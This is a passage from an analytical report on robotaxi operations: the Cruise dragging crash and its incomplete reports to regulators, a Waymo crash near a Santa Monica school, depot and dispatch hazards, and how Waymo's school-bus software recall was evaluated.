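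The day after the crash, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had improved the cars' ability to detect people close to or beneath them. Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. One event is too few to establish a rate, but a large fleet can cover five million miles quickly, as Waymo's cars did about every nine days in February 2026.

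In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their collision software so that they would remain stationary after more types of crash. It said that a car with the update would not have moved after the 2 October crash. This change is mainly the second remedy in the table. When Cruise's cars returned to public roads in 2024, they had people behind the wheel, which also met Koopman's point about safety drivers while that arrangement lasted.

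### What the regulators were told

Cruise's managers and regulators needed to know about the dragging to decide whether the other cars should keep driving. One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene that night saw evidence of it, blood and skin two to three car lengths behind Panini, and took over 100 photographs and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy.

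The remote agents had labelled the crash a minor collision, so the incident team gave it a lower severity rating and did not raise the rating until about 11:30 p.m. The team had a written procedure for serious crashes, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". For hours, managers worked from a 14-second video that ended before the pull-over. A 45-second video of the whole event became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

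At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from remote assistance centre data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees learned of this before the company briefed regulators later that day. Before the briefing, NHTSA had also asked by email whether the ADS or a remote assistant could detect that a pedestrian was trapped under the vehicle. Cruise's preparation notes for the meeting describe the movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

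Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meeting. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and answer questions, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. The DMV, which Cruise briefed in the same way, says it learned of the dragging from another agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that day and discussed the dragging in full.

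Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. According to Koopman, a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft of the first report that did not mention it. Hours after senior staff knew that the car had moved again, Cruise was still telling reporters that it had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and says the evidence does not establish that anyone meant to mislead them. That last finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and its clients were Cruise and its parent company, General Motors (GM). In a post for Stanford CIS, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's.

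The DMV initially had an incomplete account of what the car had done, whether or not Cruise intended that. Although the DMV had the authority to take the whole fleet off the road, Cruise's driverless service in California continued for three weeks, until the DMV suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise, and that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million. The California Public Utilities Commission later settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing cost and competition,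 so the crash was at most one cause of the closure.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve each crash report together with a regulatory lawyer, and that Cruise file amended reports as it learned more. It also noted that nobody at Cruise appeared to have interviewed the remote agents until an internal review weeks later. Aurora's rule that its safety organisation must analyse any crash during a remote assistance session would help with this. For a case like Panini's, the rule would also have to cover sessions that begin because of a crash.

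### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a later Waymo crash that went differently. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the street in front of it. A large SUV stood just ahead of the car. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

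According to Waymo, the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) also reports Waymo's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That figure comes from Waymo's own model and assumes the driver would have approached at the same speed. A driver who saw children and double-parked cars near a school might have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough and how Waymo responded after the impact.

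The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, north of where it had hit the girl. The car stayed there until the police arrived. The agent was probably a member of Waymo's event response team, although the NTSB doesn't say so. The team's tasks conflict here, because moving the car clears the road but can disturb evidence that the police and regulators will need.

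In Santa Monica, the agent called for help before moving the car, an order consistent with Koopman's lessons from the Cruise crash. Deciding whether to move was also much easier than in that crash, because the girl had got up and walked away, and an agent with a view of the street could have seen that she was clear of the wheels. But she had walked to the east kerb, where a northbound car would normally pull over, so the agent needed to know where she and any bystanders were standing before suggesting a path.

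The NTSB has not yet reported how long the car waited, what the agent checked, or whether the car would have moved without directions. Its final report could show whether a rule required the car to wait or whether it waited by chance.

### Pulling over without confirmation

Under Waymo's stated process, the ADS pulls the car over after a possible collision, whether or not a person has confirmed that one occurred. This design helps most when the link is down or every agent is busy, because a car that waits in a fast lane for confirmation may cause a second crash.

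The Cruise case suggests that the decision to move should depend on whether anyone is under the car or touching it, rather than on whether a collision is confirmed. Panini had already detected its collision, so a remote agent's confirmation would have given the ADS no new information. An agent could check for a person under or against the car only with a suitable view. In Panini's case, the left-hand camera that showed the woman's legs would have been far more useful than the clip of the impact.

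Waymo's sensors and rules may handle such a case better than Cruise's did, but an incident with a cat gives some reason for doubt. The Los Angeles Times describes a video in which the cat, KitKat, stayed under a stationary Waymo in San Francisco for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure the cat out. The car pulled away and killed it. A cat is much smaller than a person, and there had been no crash to alert the ADS. But the car left even though the woman crouching beside it was a large, visible sign that something might be underneath.

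A safer version of Waymo's process would let the car pull over without an agent's confirmation only if the ADS had kept track of everyone nearby throughout the impact. If it had lost track of someone, as Panini did, the car would stay put and request an agent. On a city street the delay would do little harm, given that Cruise's agents connected within five seconds. In a fast lane, the designers might set a time limit after which the car moves anyway. They would then have to decide how much risk to a possibly trapped person they would accept to reduce the risk of a second crash.

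## Depots, field crews and dispatch

After a crash or an ordinary shift, a robotaxi returns to a depot, where staff decide whether it can carry passengers again. If they release a car with a fault, the ADS and the remote agents may both be unable to detect it during the next trip.

### Releasing a car or holding it

In STPA terms, the depot's main control action is to release a car for service, which staff can also withhold. Ma and colleagues model a maintenance centre as a decision-maker separate from the car and the operations centre. Its crew inspects each car before a shift, carries out the repairs and preventive maintenance the ADS developer prescribes, and recovers stranded cars. The crew learns about faults from its own inspections and from the operations centre, which reports odd behaviour on the road. A car that detects a minor fault may drive itself back for repair.

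The table gives hypothetical examples of how each depot task could put an unfit car on the road.

| Task | If staff skip it | If staff wrongly pass it | If staff do it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Dirt on a camera hides a pedestrian | A smear on the lens spreads the glare of headlights at night | Mud from a morning trip stays on the sensors until evening |
| Calibration | A camera that is out of line misplaces a cyclist | The test accepts a sensor that is slightly outside its limits | The car carries passengers between a bumper repair and the recalibration it needs |
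| Repair | A car with a known brake fault returns to service | A technician clears the warning without curing the fault | A fault that could wait a day waits a week and gets worse |
| Charging | The car runs out of charge in traffic | The gauge of an ageing battery reads too high | Cars with low batteries stay out because the chargers are full |
| Pre-service check | Nobody notices a door that does not latch | An inspector ticks the list without looking | Dispatch assigns a trip before the inspector finishes |

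Even small calibration errors can matter. A camera that points one degree to one side misplaces a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, so someone in the road could appear to be on the kerb. The ADS can compare the camera with its other sensors, but this doesn't help if they all share the error. That could happen if someone at the depot moved the target that staff use to calibrate the sensors, and every car calibrated there afterwards would leave with the same error.

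A strict inspection also keeps sound cars off the road. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a depot inspects 1,000 cars a day and two of them have a dangerous fault. If the inspection catches 95% of dangerous faults and wrongly fails 3% of sound cars, staff hold about 32 cars a day, of which 30 are fine, and release a dangerous one about every ten days. If managers relax the check so that it wrongly fails only 1% of sound cars but catches only 80% of dangerous faults, the depot gains about 20 cars a day but releases a dangerous one every two or three days. Managers see the extra cars in the next morning's figures, but the added risk is harder to see because most of the faulty cars will finish their shift without a crash.

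Depot staff may also know little about how a car behaved on its last shift. Rudin and colleagues, in their MITRE study of operations centres, explain that a car on the road sends only selected data over the mobile network. The full log can reach terabytes within several hours and usually leaves the car over a wired connection at the depot. Companies often use that log to count afterwards how often a car swerved or braked hard. A car that has started to brake oddly could therefore pass inspection and go out again before anyone has examined its log. A company could prevent this by holding each car until software has searched its log for such events, but the cars would spend more time off the road.

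There is little public evidence on how well depots do this work. Senator Markey asked companies about remote assistance, so their replies contain no inspection checklists, calibration limits or counts of cars that failed a check. Aurora mentions sensor calibration only as one of the skills in a Dallas training programme that it supports. Ma and colleagues focus on remote operators and assume that the fleet's inspections are sufficient to keep it running as intended. Only one of their 20 hazard scenarios starts in the maintenance centre, but given this focus and assumption, that isn't evidence that depots contribute little to the risk.

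### Where and when cars may run

Dispatch decides which of the released cars go out, when, and to which streets. In Ma and colleagues' model, the fleet operator must enforce the developer's limits on where the ADS may drive and any narrower limits of its own. The fleet in the model may drive in light rain or snow, but not through standing water or on icy roads. Dispatch can act on a forecast before a car is driving in heavy rain and can detect it, as Waymo did when it paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. ahead of storms in November.

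If dispatch recalls cars to the depot late, they have to drive through the conditions that prompted the recall, such as the junctions left dark by the San Francisco blackout. Parking nearby may be safer, provided that dispatch knows where there is room.

Dispatch also has to match the number of cars in service to the remote help available. Of the measures Zoox says it takes when its remote agents are stretched, only reducing robotaxi availability lowers the number of requests for help, and it takes time to work. If trips last 20 minutes, a car that picks up a passenger just before the reduction stays on the road for another 20 minutes and then has to find somewhere to park. A queue of help requests can form much faster than that, so Zoox would need to reduce availability well before its agents were fully busy. Its letter doesn't give the threshold for doing so or the number of times Zoox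 has had to.

Rudin and colleagues suggest similar responses when the queue of requests lengthens: add agents, take vehicles off the road, or answer the highest-risk requests first. Answering by risk is the quickest option because it doesn't require more staff or fewer cars. A car in front of an ambulance would no longer have to wait behind one whose cabin needs a cleanliness check. This helps only if the software can tell which requests are urgent. The car in the roadworks example could not show that its request was urgent, because the request included nothing about the traffic queued behind it.

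Somebody also needs the authority to order a recall. Rudin and colleagues expect the operations centre's manager or shift leaders to decide on immediate measures, while a longer pause or a grounding may need approval from senior management. This division works if the manager or shift leader can stop the service before seeking approval; otherwise, cars keep getting stuck while they wait for it.

The study also recommends balancing risk against ridership and the fleet's time in service, and it includes fleet downtime among ten proposed measures of a centre's performance. A manager judged on downtime has a reason to delay a recall. Companies could reduce that pressure by counting precautionary pauses separately.

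Two of the other measures are the time between learning that an avoidance area is needed and sending it to the fleet, and the number of cars that enter the area anyway. The study highlights cars that are already inside the area when it takes effect, or about to enter it. At 20 mph, a car covers about 1.7 miles in five minutes, so if a company took that long to block off the streets around a fire, a car that started more than a mile away could already be there. Dispatch would then need to take a further step, such as having a remote agent attend to each car inside the area, because adding a boundary to the map does not move those cars out.

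A blackout can lead an operator to recall more cars to a depot and also reduce what staff there can do for them. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo started returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. Waymo did not specify in its account what had stopped working there. A depot without power can't charge cars, and may not be able to collect their logs or run diagnostic tests.

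Rudin and colleagues advise operations centres to prepare an alternate site and decide in advance how long the main one can be down. The same advice would suit depots, whose alternate sites would need parking space and chargers on a different part of the grid. Waymo resumed service the next day except in limited areas that still had no power, which shows that dispatch can also restrict service by district instead of stopping it.

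### Recovering a stuck car

When neither the ADS nor a remote agent can get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo's event response team arranges towing, Motional may send nearby field support staff, and Tesla's field representatives recover cars manually. Rudin and colleagues stress that a remote operations centre complements such local teams and cannot replace them.

According to Ma and colleagues, a car that has stopped after a traffic accident should, at a minimum, automatically disable the ADS, turn on the hazard lights, unlock the doors and disconnect the main battery. These steps protect passengers and rescuers, but an electric car cannot drive without its main battery, so it may need a tow truck when a driver could otherwise have moved it. Purpose-built robotaxis such as Zoox's have no steering wheel or pedals, so a person cannot drive them manually even with the battery connected.

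Changing from automated to manual control is risky because two controllers may act on the car at once. Suppose a car has requested help with a blocked lane, and a crew member walks in front of it just as a remote agent answers. If the answer lets the car proceed, it may start to move, and the crew member's safety then depends on the ADS detecting them. Maintenance workers in factories prevent such accidents by locking a machine's power off until they have finished. A robotaxi could have a similar lock that keeps the ADS disabled until the person beside the car releases it. None of the letters to Markey describes how a crew takes control from the ADS or gives it back.

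Field crews work far more slowly than remote agents. To illustrate with invented figures, an agent who takes 30 seconds per request can answer 120 an hour, but a crew that needs 45 minutes per car, including travel, can recover only about ten in an eight-hour shift. Ten such crews would have needed about five hours to collect the 62 cars that Waymo retrieved during the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how long its cars had been stopped before the company took corrective action, but Waymo did not give a time in its reply.

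Passengers may also have to wait. Waymo's rider support team contacts them when the car's software detects that a trip has been interrupted. The company tells riders in a car that can't proceed to stay seated with their belts on, though they may leave if they judge it best. Staying in the car is reasonable advice on a fast road, but the length of the wait then affects safety, because a passenger who gives up after half an hour may step out into traffic.

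Rudin and colleagues propose measuring the time from every unplanned stop in the road until the car moves again or a field crew recovers it. They prefer the full distribution of these times to California's measure, which counts stops longer than two minutes. They would also count every time a field crew has to go to a car. With both measures, a regulator could distinguish a company whose cars rarely need a crew from one whose crews arrive quickly.

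Crews then have to drive some of the cars back. There is little public evidence on how often staff crash while driving fleet vehicles manually. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the ADS was on within 30 seconds of impact, so it leaves out crashes that happen well into a manual drive to the depot. The letters to Markey contain no figures for such crashes either.

Crews probably drive recovered cars only short distances. If each of the 62 cars travelled five miles under manual control, the total was 310 miles. Even at ten crashes per million miles, the chance of a crash in that distance would be about 0.3%. Crew members probably face more danger on foot beside a car in live traffic. Staff who drive fleet vehicles all day to test them are more exposed to crashes because they cover many more miles.

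### When police or firefighters have to move the car

Police officers and firefighters may reach a stuck car before any crew does. California requires companies to give them a plan that explains how to disengage the ADS and get the car off the road, but a firefighter may still have to remember different instructions for each company's vehicles during an emergency. Moving the car also takes the firefighter away from that emergency, and calling the company first may take longer than moving the car. During the blackout, dispatchers spent most of an hour on hold.

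Waymo's count of two blackout cases covers only cars that first responders disengaged and moved by hand. Rudin and colleagues propose a broader measure, which includes every occasion when responders have to change their route or adjust their work at a scene because of an automated vehicle. An ambulance that has to go around a stalled robotaxi would count even if nobody touches the car. This measure is closer to the harm that matters, which is delay to an emergency service. Companies would depend on cities for much of the data, since a driverless car may have no record of why an ambulance turned around.

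Tesla allows remote driving at low speed, which can clear the road sooner than sending someone to the car. But a person standing beside the car can see underneath it, which the Cruise crash showed to be essential after a collision. Remote driving therefore suits a car that has only stopped in a bad place better than one that has hit something.

### How contractors divide the work

Several companies may handle the same car in a single day. Waymo attributes its depot jobs to its investment in "AV operations partners" and uses vendors for its remote agents abroad. Tesla and Aurora employ their remote agents directly. According to Rudin and colleagues, contractors from several agencies may staff an operations centre while another firm recovers the cars. The fleet operator may also be a different company from the ADS developer, as when a ride-hailing service adds robotaxis.

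According to the study, contractors help a service grow, and a contract can set the same requirements in every city. But procedures change often while the technology is still developing, and each change has to reach every contractor's staff. Ma and colleagues are unsure how much fleet operators and the developers that sell them vehicles tell each other, and question whether operators know enough about the ADS and its maintenance to keep the service safe.

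Dividing work between firms can create a hazard even when each firm meets its contract. Suppose a recovery contractor finds a robotaxi on a high kerb, drives it back and records a successful recovery. A second contractor, which runs the depot, finds no fault message and releases the car. The impact with the kerb moved a sensor, but neither firm checked for this, so the car returns to service with a calibration error. To prevent this, the fleet operator could automatically hold every car that a crew or first responder has moved, and release it only after a full inspection.

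Payment terms could weaken such a rule. If a depot contractor is paid for having cars ready at 6 a.m., each hold costs it money, and an inspector who doubts a sensor has to argue against the employer's interest. The operator could pay the same for a justified hold as for a release, and check a sample of holds and releases.

California's commission has asked whether to require background checks for recovery staff who may meet a child travelling alone. Waymo replied that companies should set out their protections for these children in their safety plans. Rudin and colleagues call vendor integration and coordination with local teams critical, but leave both to future research.

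## Software updates as a control on the whole fleet

Depot staff can hold back individual cars they have doubts about, while a software release changes how every car in the fleet drives. Engineers may need weeks of trips to find out whether the release helped.

### From a logged trip to a new release

The update process starts with records of what cars and remote agents did. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product and internal policies. May Mobility adds every proposal an agent makes to the vehicle's log and creates tickets for staff to review the proposals. It also records agents' screens, which is useful because it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends.

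Engineers look for a pattern in these records, work out its cause, change the software and test the new version. Once someone has approved the release, the company installs it on some of the cars and watches them. If nothing goes wrong, it installs the release on the rest. Otherwise, it can write an urgent repair (a hotfix) or return the cars to the previous version (a rollback).

Companies have published little about who makes these decisions. In the school bus recall report it filed with NHTSA in December 2025, Waymo says its Field Safety Committee can order a hotfix outside the normal release schedule and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Waymo doesn't say who sits on either body or what evidence a release needs before approval. It doesn't mention rollback, and neither do Aurora, May Mobility or Motional in their letters to Senator Markey about remote assistance.

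A rollback is quick if the last release caused the fault, but it also removes every other improvement in that release. The older a release is, the more a company loses by rolling it back. When Waymo's committee ordered the school bus hotfix, the faulty release was ten weeks old.

Installing a release in stages limits the damage from common faults but is less useful against rare ones. Suppose a fault would cause two violations a week across a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the company tries the release on 100 cars for a week, it has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one violation. With 1,000 cars for two weeks, the chance rises to about 74%, but a third of the fleet has the fault during the trial.

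### How one release changed what cars did at school buses

Waymo's cars have long had features to stop them from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

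The new predictions brought two sensible rules into conflict, waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way, and the ADS prioritized the wrong one. The older software had applied both rules together without this result. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no part had broken. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 systems in the recall had the defect.

The table combines Waymo's account with those of the schools and regulators.

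| Date | Waymo | Schools and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Deploys the August release broadly | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case | |
| 17 October | | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix | |
| 5 November | Starts installing the hotfix and writes to reassure the Austin school district | |
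| 17 November | Finishes installing it | |
| 20 November | | Austin counts 19 violations and demands a pause during school hours |
| 1 December | | Austin records a 20th violation |
| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall | |
| 10 December | Files the recall report | |
| 19 December | | A bus camera in Austin records another violation |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote agent gives a wrong answer and a car passes a bus | Austin's count reaches 24 |
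| 6 November 2026 | | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

The hotfix reached the last car eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo could repair every affected car in 12 days because it owns the whole fleet and did not have to wait for owners to visit a dealer. Cruise also changed a rule across its whole fleet in its 2023 recall.

The August release doesn't explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six violations in Atlanta since May 2025, so at least one may have happened months before the release existed. Austin's count goes back to the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had deployed the release broadly. In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the violations the two districts had recorded. Some of those violations may not have led to a citation,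 but the dates suggest a second cause was present from the beginning, which a repair for the August fault would have left in place.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin Independent School District's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), states that five of the 19 violations occurred after Waymo's reassurance on 5 November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix, because Waymo was installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have had it yet. They are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

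The violation on 1 December is harder to explain this way. A Reuters report in the AI Incident Database quotes the district as saying the violation showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns". Waymo and the district also ran a joint test with two of Waymo's cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers, supplied by the district. According to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature, a district official said staff met every request Waymo made in the four-hour session, but "another two or three violations" followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had collected data on different light patterns in the session, and that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update.

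School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the Austin total as 24 by mid-January, five more than on 20 November. Before 20 November, the district had been recording 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded seven or eight more by mid-January, allowing for holidays that left about five school weeks. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer. The January figures therefore show that the hotfix had not ended the violations, but not whether it had reduced them. Atlanta's total also rose, from six to nine, according to Education Week (2026).

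### Austin's request to stop during school hours

The district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed further updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

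Waymo refused to stop. Austin ISD's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

Waymo had some reason to object to the pause, which would have covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. No company can guarantee that its cars will never break a traffic law, and if the fix had worked, the pause would have deprived riders of the service for little gain in safety.

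But a pause takes effect at once, whereas a software repair takes weeks, so a pause can protect people while engineers find out whether the repair works. Waymo later recalled 3,871 systems because its software could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones, and NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Waymo may have acted differently over the school buses because it thought it already had a remedy, but it had less reason to be sure after the violation on 1 December. A narrower measure, such as keeping cars away from known bus stops at pickup times, might have given most of the protection with less disruption to service.

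### How a company can tell that a fix worked

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers" around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). He said this about three weeks after Waymo finished installing them, a period that included the Thanksgiving holiday. Waymo may have based this claim on simulation and data from other cities, but it did not publish a violation rate for its own cars or for human drivers.

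Waymo's other comparisons with human drivers measure crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, and notes that two independent analyses support Waymo's general claim to be safer than human drivers. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still pass school buses illegally, because most such violations don't end in a crash. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. Vishay Nihalani, who directs product management operations at Waymo, told ABC News that people shouldn't expect perfection, but that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars must follow the rules.

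To judge the fix, Waymo needs the number of violations and the number of times its cars met a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of these encounters for every car. It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, which matters because a company's own monitoring can miss the same things its cars miss. If the ADS doesn't recognise that a bus has its signals on, the log may show an ordinary pass.

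Waymo's field monitoring caught the case on 22 September, and its engineers noticed in October that such events were becoming more common. Much of the other evidence came from people outside the company. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September, which led NHTSA to investigate. The Atlanta case then prompted the Austin district to review its own bus footage. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes an official as saying that the district's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations.

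Bus cameras don't depend on what the ADS detects, so they can also measure how much the company's monitoring misses. If, for example, cameras find 20 violations in a city and the company's logs had already flagged 15 of them, the monitoring catches about three in four. In a city without bus cameras, the true number would then be about a third higher than the logs show, if the monitoring works equally well there.

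### The recall query of November 2026

In its first investigation, NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents" and found that "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025. It closed that investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The query could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

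Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the rate may still have fallen. The period after the fix is almost a year, while most of the earlier incidents the districts reported happened in one autumn, and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

By late January, the Austin and Atlanta districts had reported about 25 violations up to the fix and eight after it. If NHTSA counted all of these, the "majority" that came after the fix must include at least 18 more violations. Those could have happened later in the year or in other cities, or Waymo may have found them in its own records.

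Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This would be strong evidence of improvement if schools and police had continued to record violations as before, because Austin's old rate would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. But citation counts are unreliable. NHTSA's filing lists eight from the Austin district, while a district spokesperson told CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th by 1 December. Even if violations did stop in March, the cause may have been a change made after the November hotfix rather than the hotfix itself.

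NHTSA previously closed a 14-month inquiry into Waymo, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). With RQ26006, it is checking what happened after a recall. A regulator needs this feedback to control a fleet through software repairs.

### Why an onboard fix can miss a fault that involves remote agents

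A Waymo can pass a stopped school bus in at least two ways. The ADS can decide to move on its own, as it did under the August release, or it can stop, request help and move after an agent's wrong answer, as happened on East Oltorf Street in January. The hotfix prevents the ADS from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus. Waymo says the same release includes other improvements around school buses, but its recall report doesn't mention agents, their screens or the wording of questions.

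Fixing the first route could increase errors through the second. Suppose cars wrongly pass ten buses a week by their own decision. A hotfix reduces this to one, partly by making cars stop and request help more often, which produces 500 extra requests a week about buses with active signals. If agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of these requests, five more cars pass a bus, so the total falls from ten to six. Engineers who tested only the onboard software would have expected it to fall to one. Replaying old trips wouldn't have revealed the other five errors, because the recordings contain no answers to requests that the old software never sent. There is no public information on whether the November hotfix changed the number of requests.

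Before the East Oltorf Street incident, NHTSA had already allowed for the possibility that remote assistance played a part in violations. In its December questions, it defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". It also asked what criteria the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus, when each car had requested help, and how Waymo changes the remote assistance interface. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the agent's error, and could show how many of the earlier violations also involved an agent.

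If agents played a part in many of the incidents after the fix, Waymo would need to change the question, the agents' training, or how the ADS responds to a "No". If they played a part in few, the cause is more likely to be in the onboard software. NTSB is also investigating a violation involving a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, two days after the one on East Oltorf Street. Its preliminary report doesn't specify whether an agent played a part in it.

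### When agents have learned the old software

Agents learn from experience which requests are routine and how a car will act on an answer. These expectations are part of their process model, and an update can also make them wrong overnight without changing anything on the agents' screens.

Waymo's cars send confirmation requests to agents at dark traffic signals. Suppose agents receive 100 of these a day and should refuse five. A software update then lets the cars handle 80 of the easy cases alone. Agents now receive 20 requests a day and should still refuse five, so the share that needs a refusal has risen from 5% to 25%. Now suppose an agent sees an unclear picture of a kind that is twice as common when the car should wait. The chance that the car should wait was about 10% before the update and is 40% after it. An agent who still relies on the old experience will confirm too readily, even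 with the same eyesight and care as before.

An update can also change how a car acts on an agent's answer. Under one version, a car that receives "No" to a question about a school bus might check the bus's lights again before moving. If the next version moves as soon as it receives the answer, an agent who still expects the second check may reply too quickly. The opposite change is mostly a nuisance, because an agent who doesn't know about the added check will only be slower than necessary.

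Staged releases make this harder. From 5 to 17 November 2025, some of Waymo's cars had the hotfix and others did not, so an agent could have helped one of each within a minute. Showing the software version on the agent's screen would help only if agents knew how the difference between versions affected their answers.

An agent who passed Waymo's six-monthly recertification just before the August release would have worked with both that version and the November one before the next test in February. Waymo may brief agents on changes between tests, but a test every six months can't guarantee that they understand the current software. Zoox retrains agents when their tools change, which would cover a new button but not necessarily a change in the requests that cars send. To close this gap, a company could make agents' training part of each release. Engineers would list every request that the update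 adds, removes or changes, and agents would practise with those changes before any car received the update.

### Learning from agents' answers

Remote sessions can also help train the cars. According to Motional's letter, path plans that a person has reviewed, combined with the car's own data, can become "high-confidence training data". Motional intends this to reduce the need for help over time and to share what one car has learned with the whole fleet. If it works, one agent's good solution to an unusual junction could prevent thousands of later requests.

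An agent's wrong answer can spread in the same way. At first it affects one car, but if engineers train the ADS on it, every car may learn to repeat the mistake, and with enough confidence that it no longer sends a request. Agents would then have no chance to catch the error, and the falling request rate would look like an improvement.

Wrong answers in training data do more harm when they form a pattern. Suppose engineers train on 10,000 answers about school buses and 100 are wrong. If the errors are random, the 9,900 correct answers will mostly outweigh them. But if 80 of the errors come from 100 scenes in which passing traffic partly hides the bus, the ADS will learn the wrong answer for those scenes. The overall error rate is 1% in both cases, so a company that checks only that rate would miss the difference.

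A session's outcome is a poor test of whether the agent's answer was right. The car on East Oltorf Street completed its manoeuvre without a crash, so a program that accepted every smoothly completed session as a good example would store the agent's "No" as correct. Motional's human review should catch some of these errors, though the company's letter doesn't describe how reviewers work. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may just agree with it.

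Later footage is often a better check. If an agent answers "No" and the stop arm folds in ten seconds later, the arm was out when the agent answered. Software could search recordings for such contradictions and send them to a reviewer who hasn't seen the original answer. This works better for stop arms and traffic lights, whose state often becomes clear within a minute, than for suggested paths, because a car that follows one path doesn't record what would have happened on another.

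## What evidence could show that the whole operation is safe

Companies respond to worries about tired agents, badly calibrated cameras and faulty releases by counting crashes. A robotaxi's crash record on public roads already reflects the work of its agents, depot staff and engineers. If any of them often caused serious harm, the number of crashes per mile should show it.

### The argument from crash rates

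Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the company's percentages.

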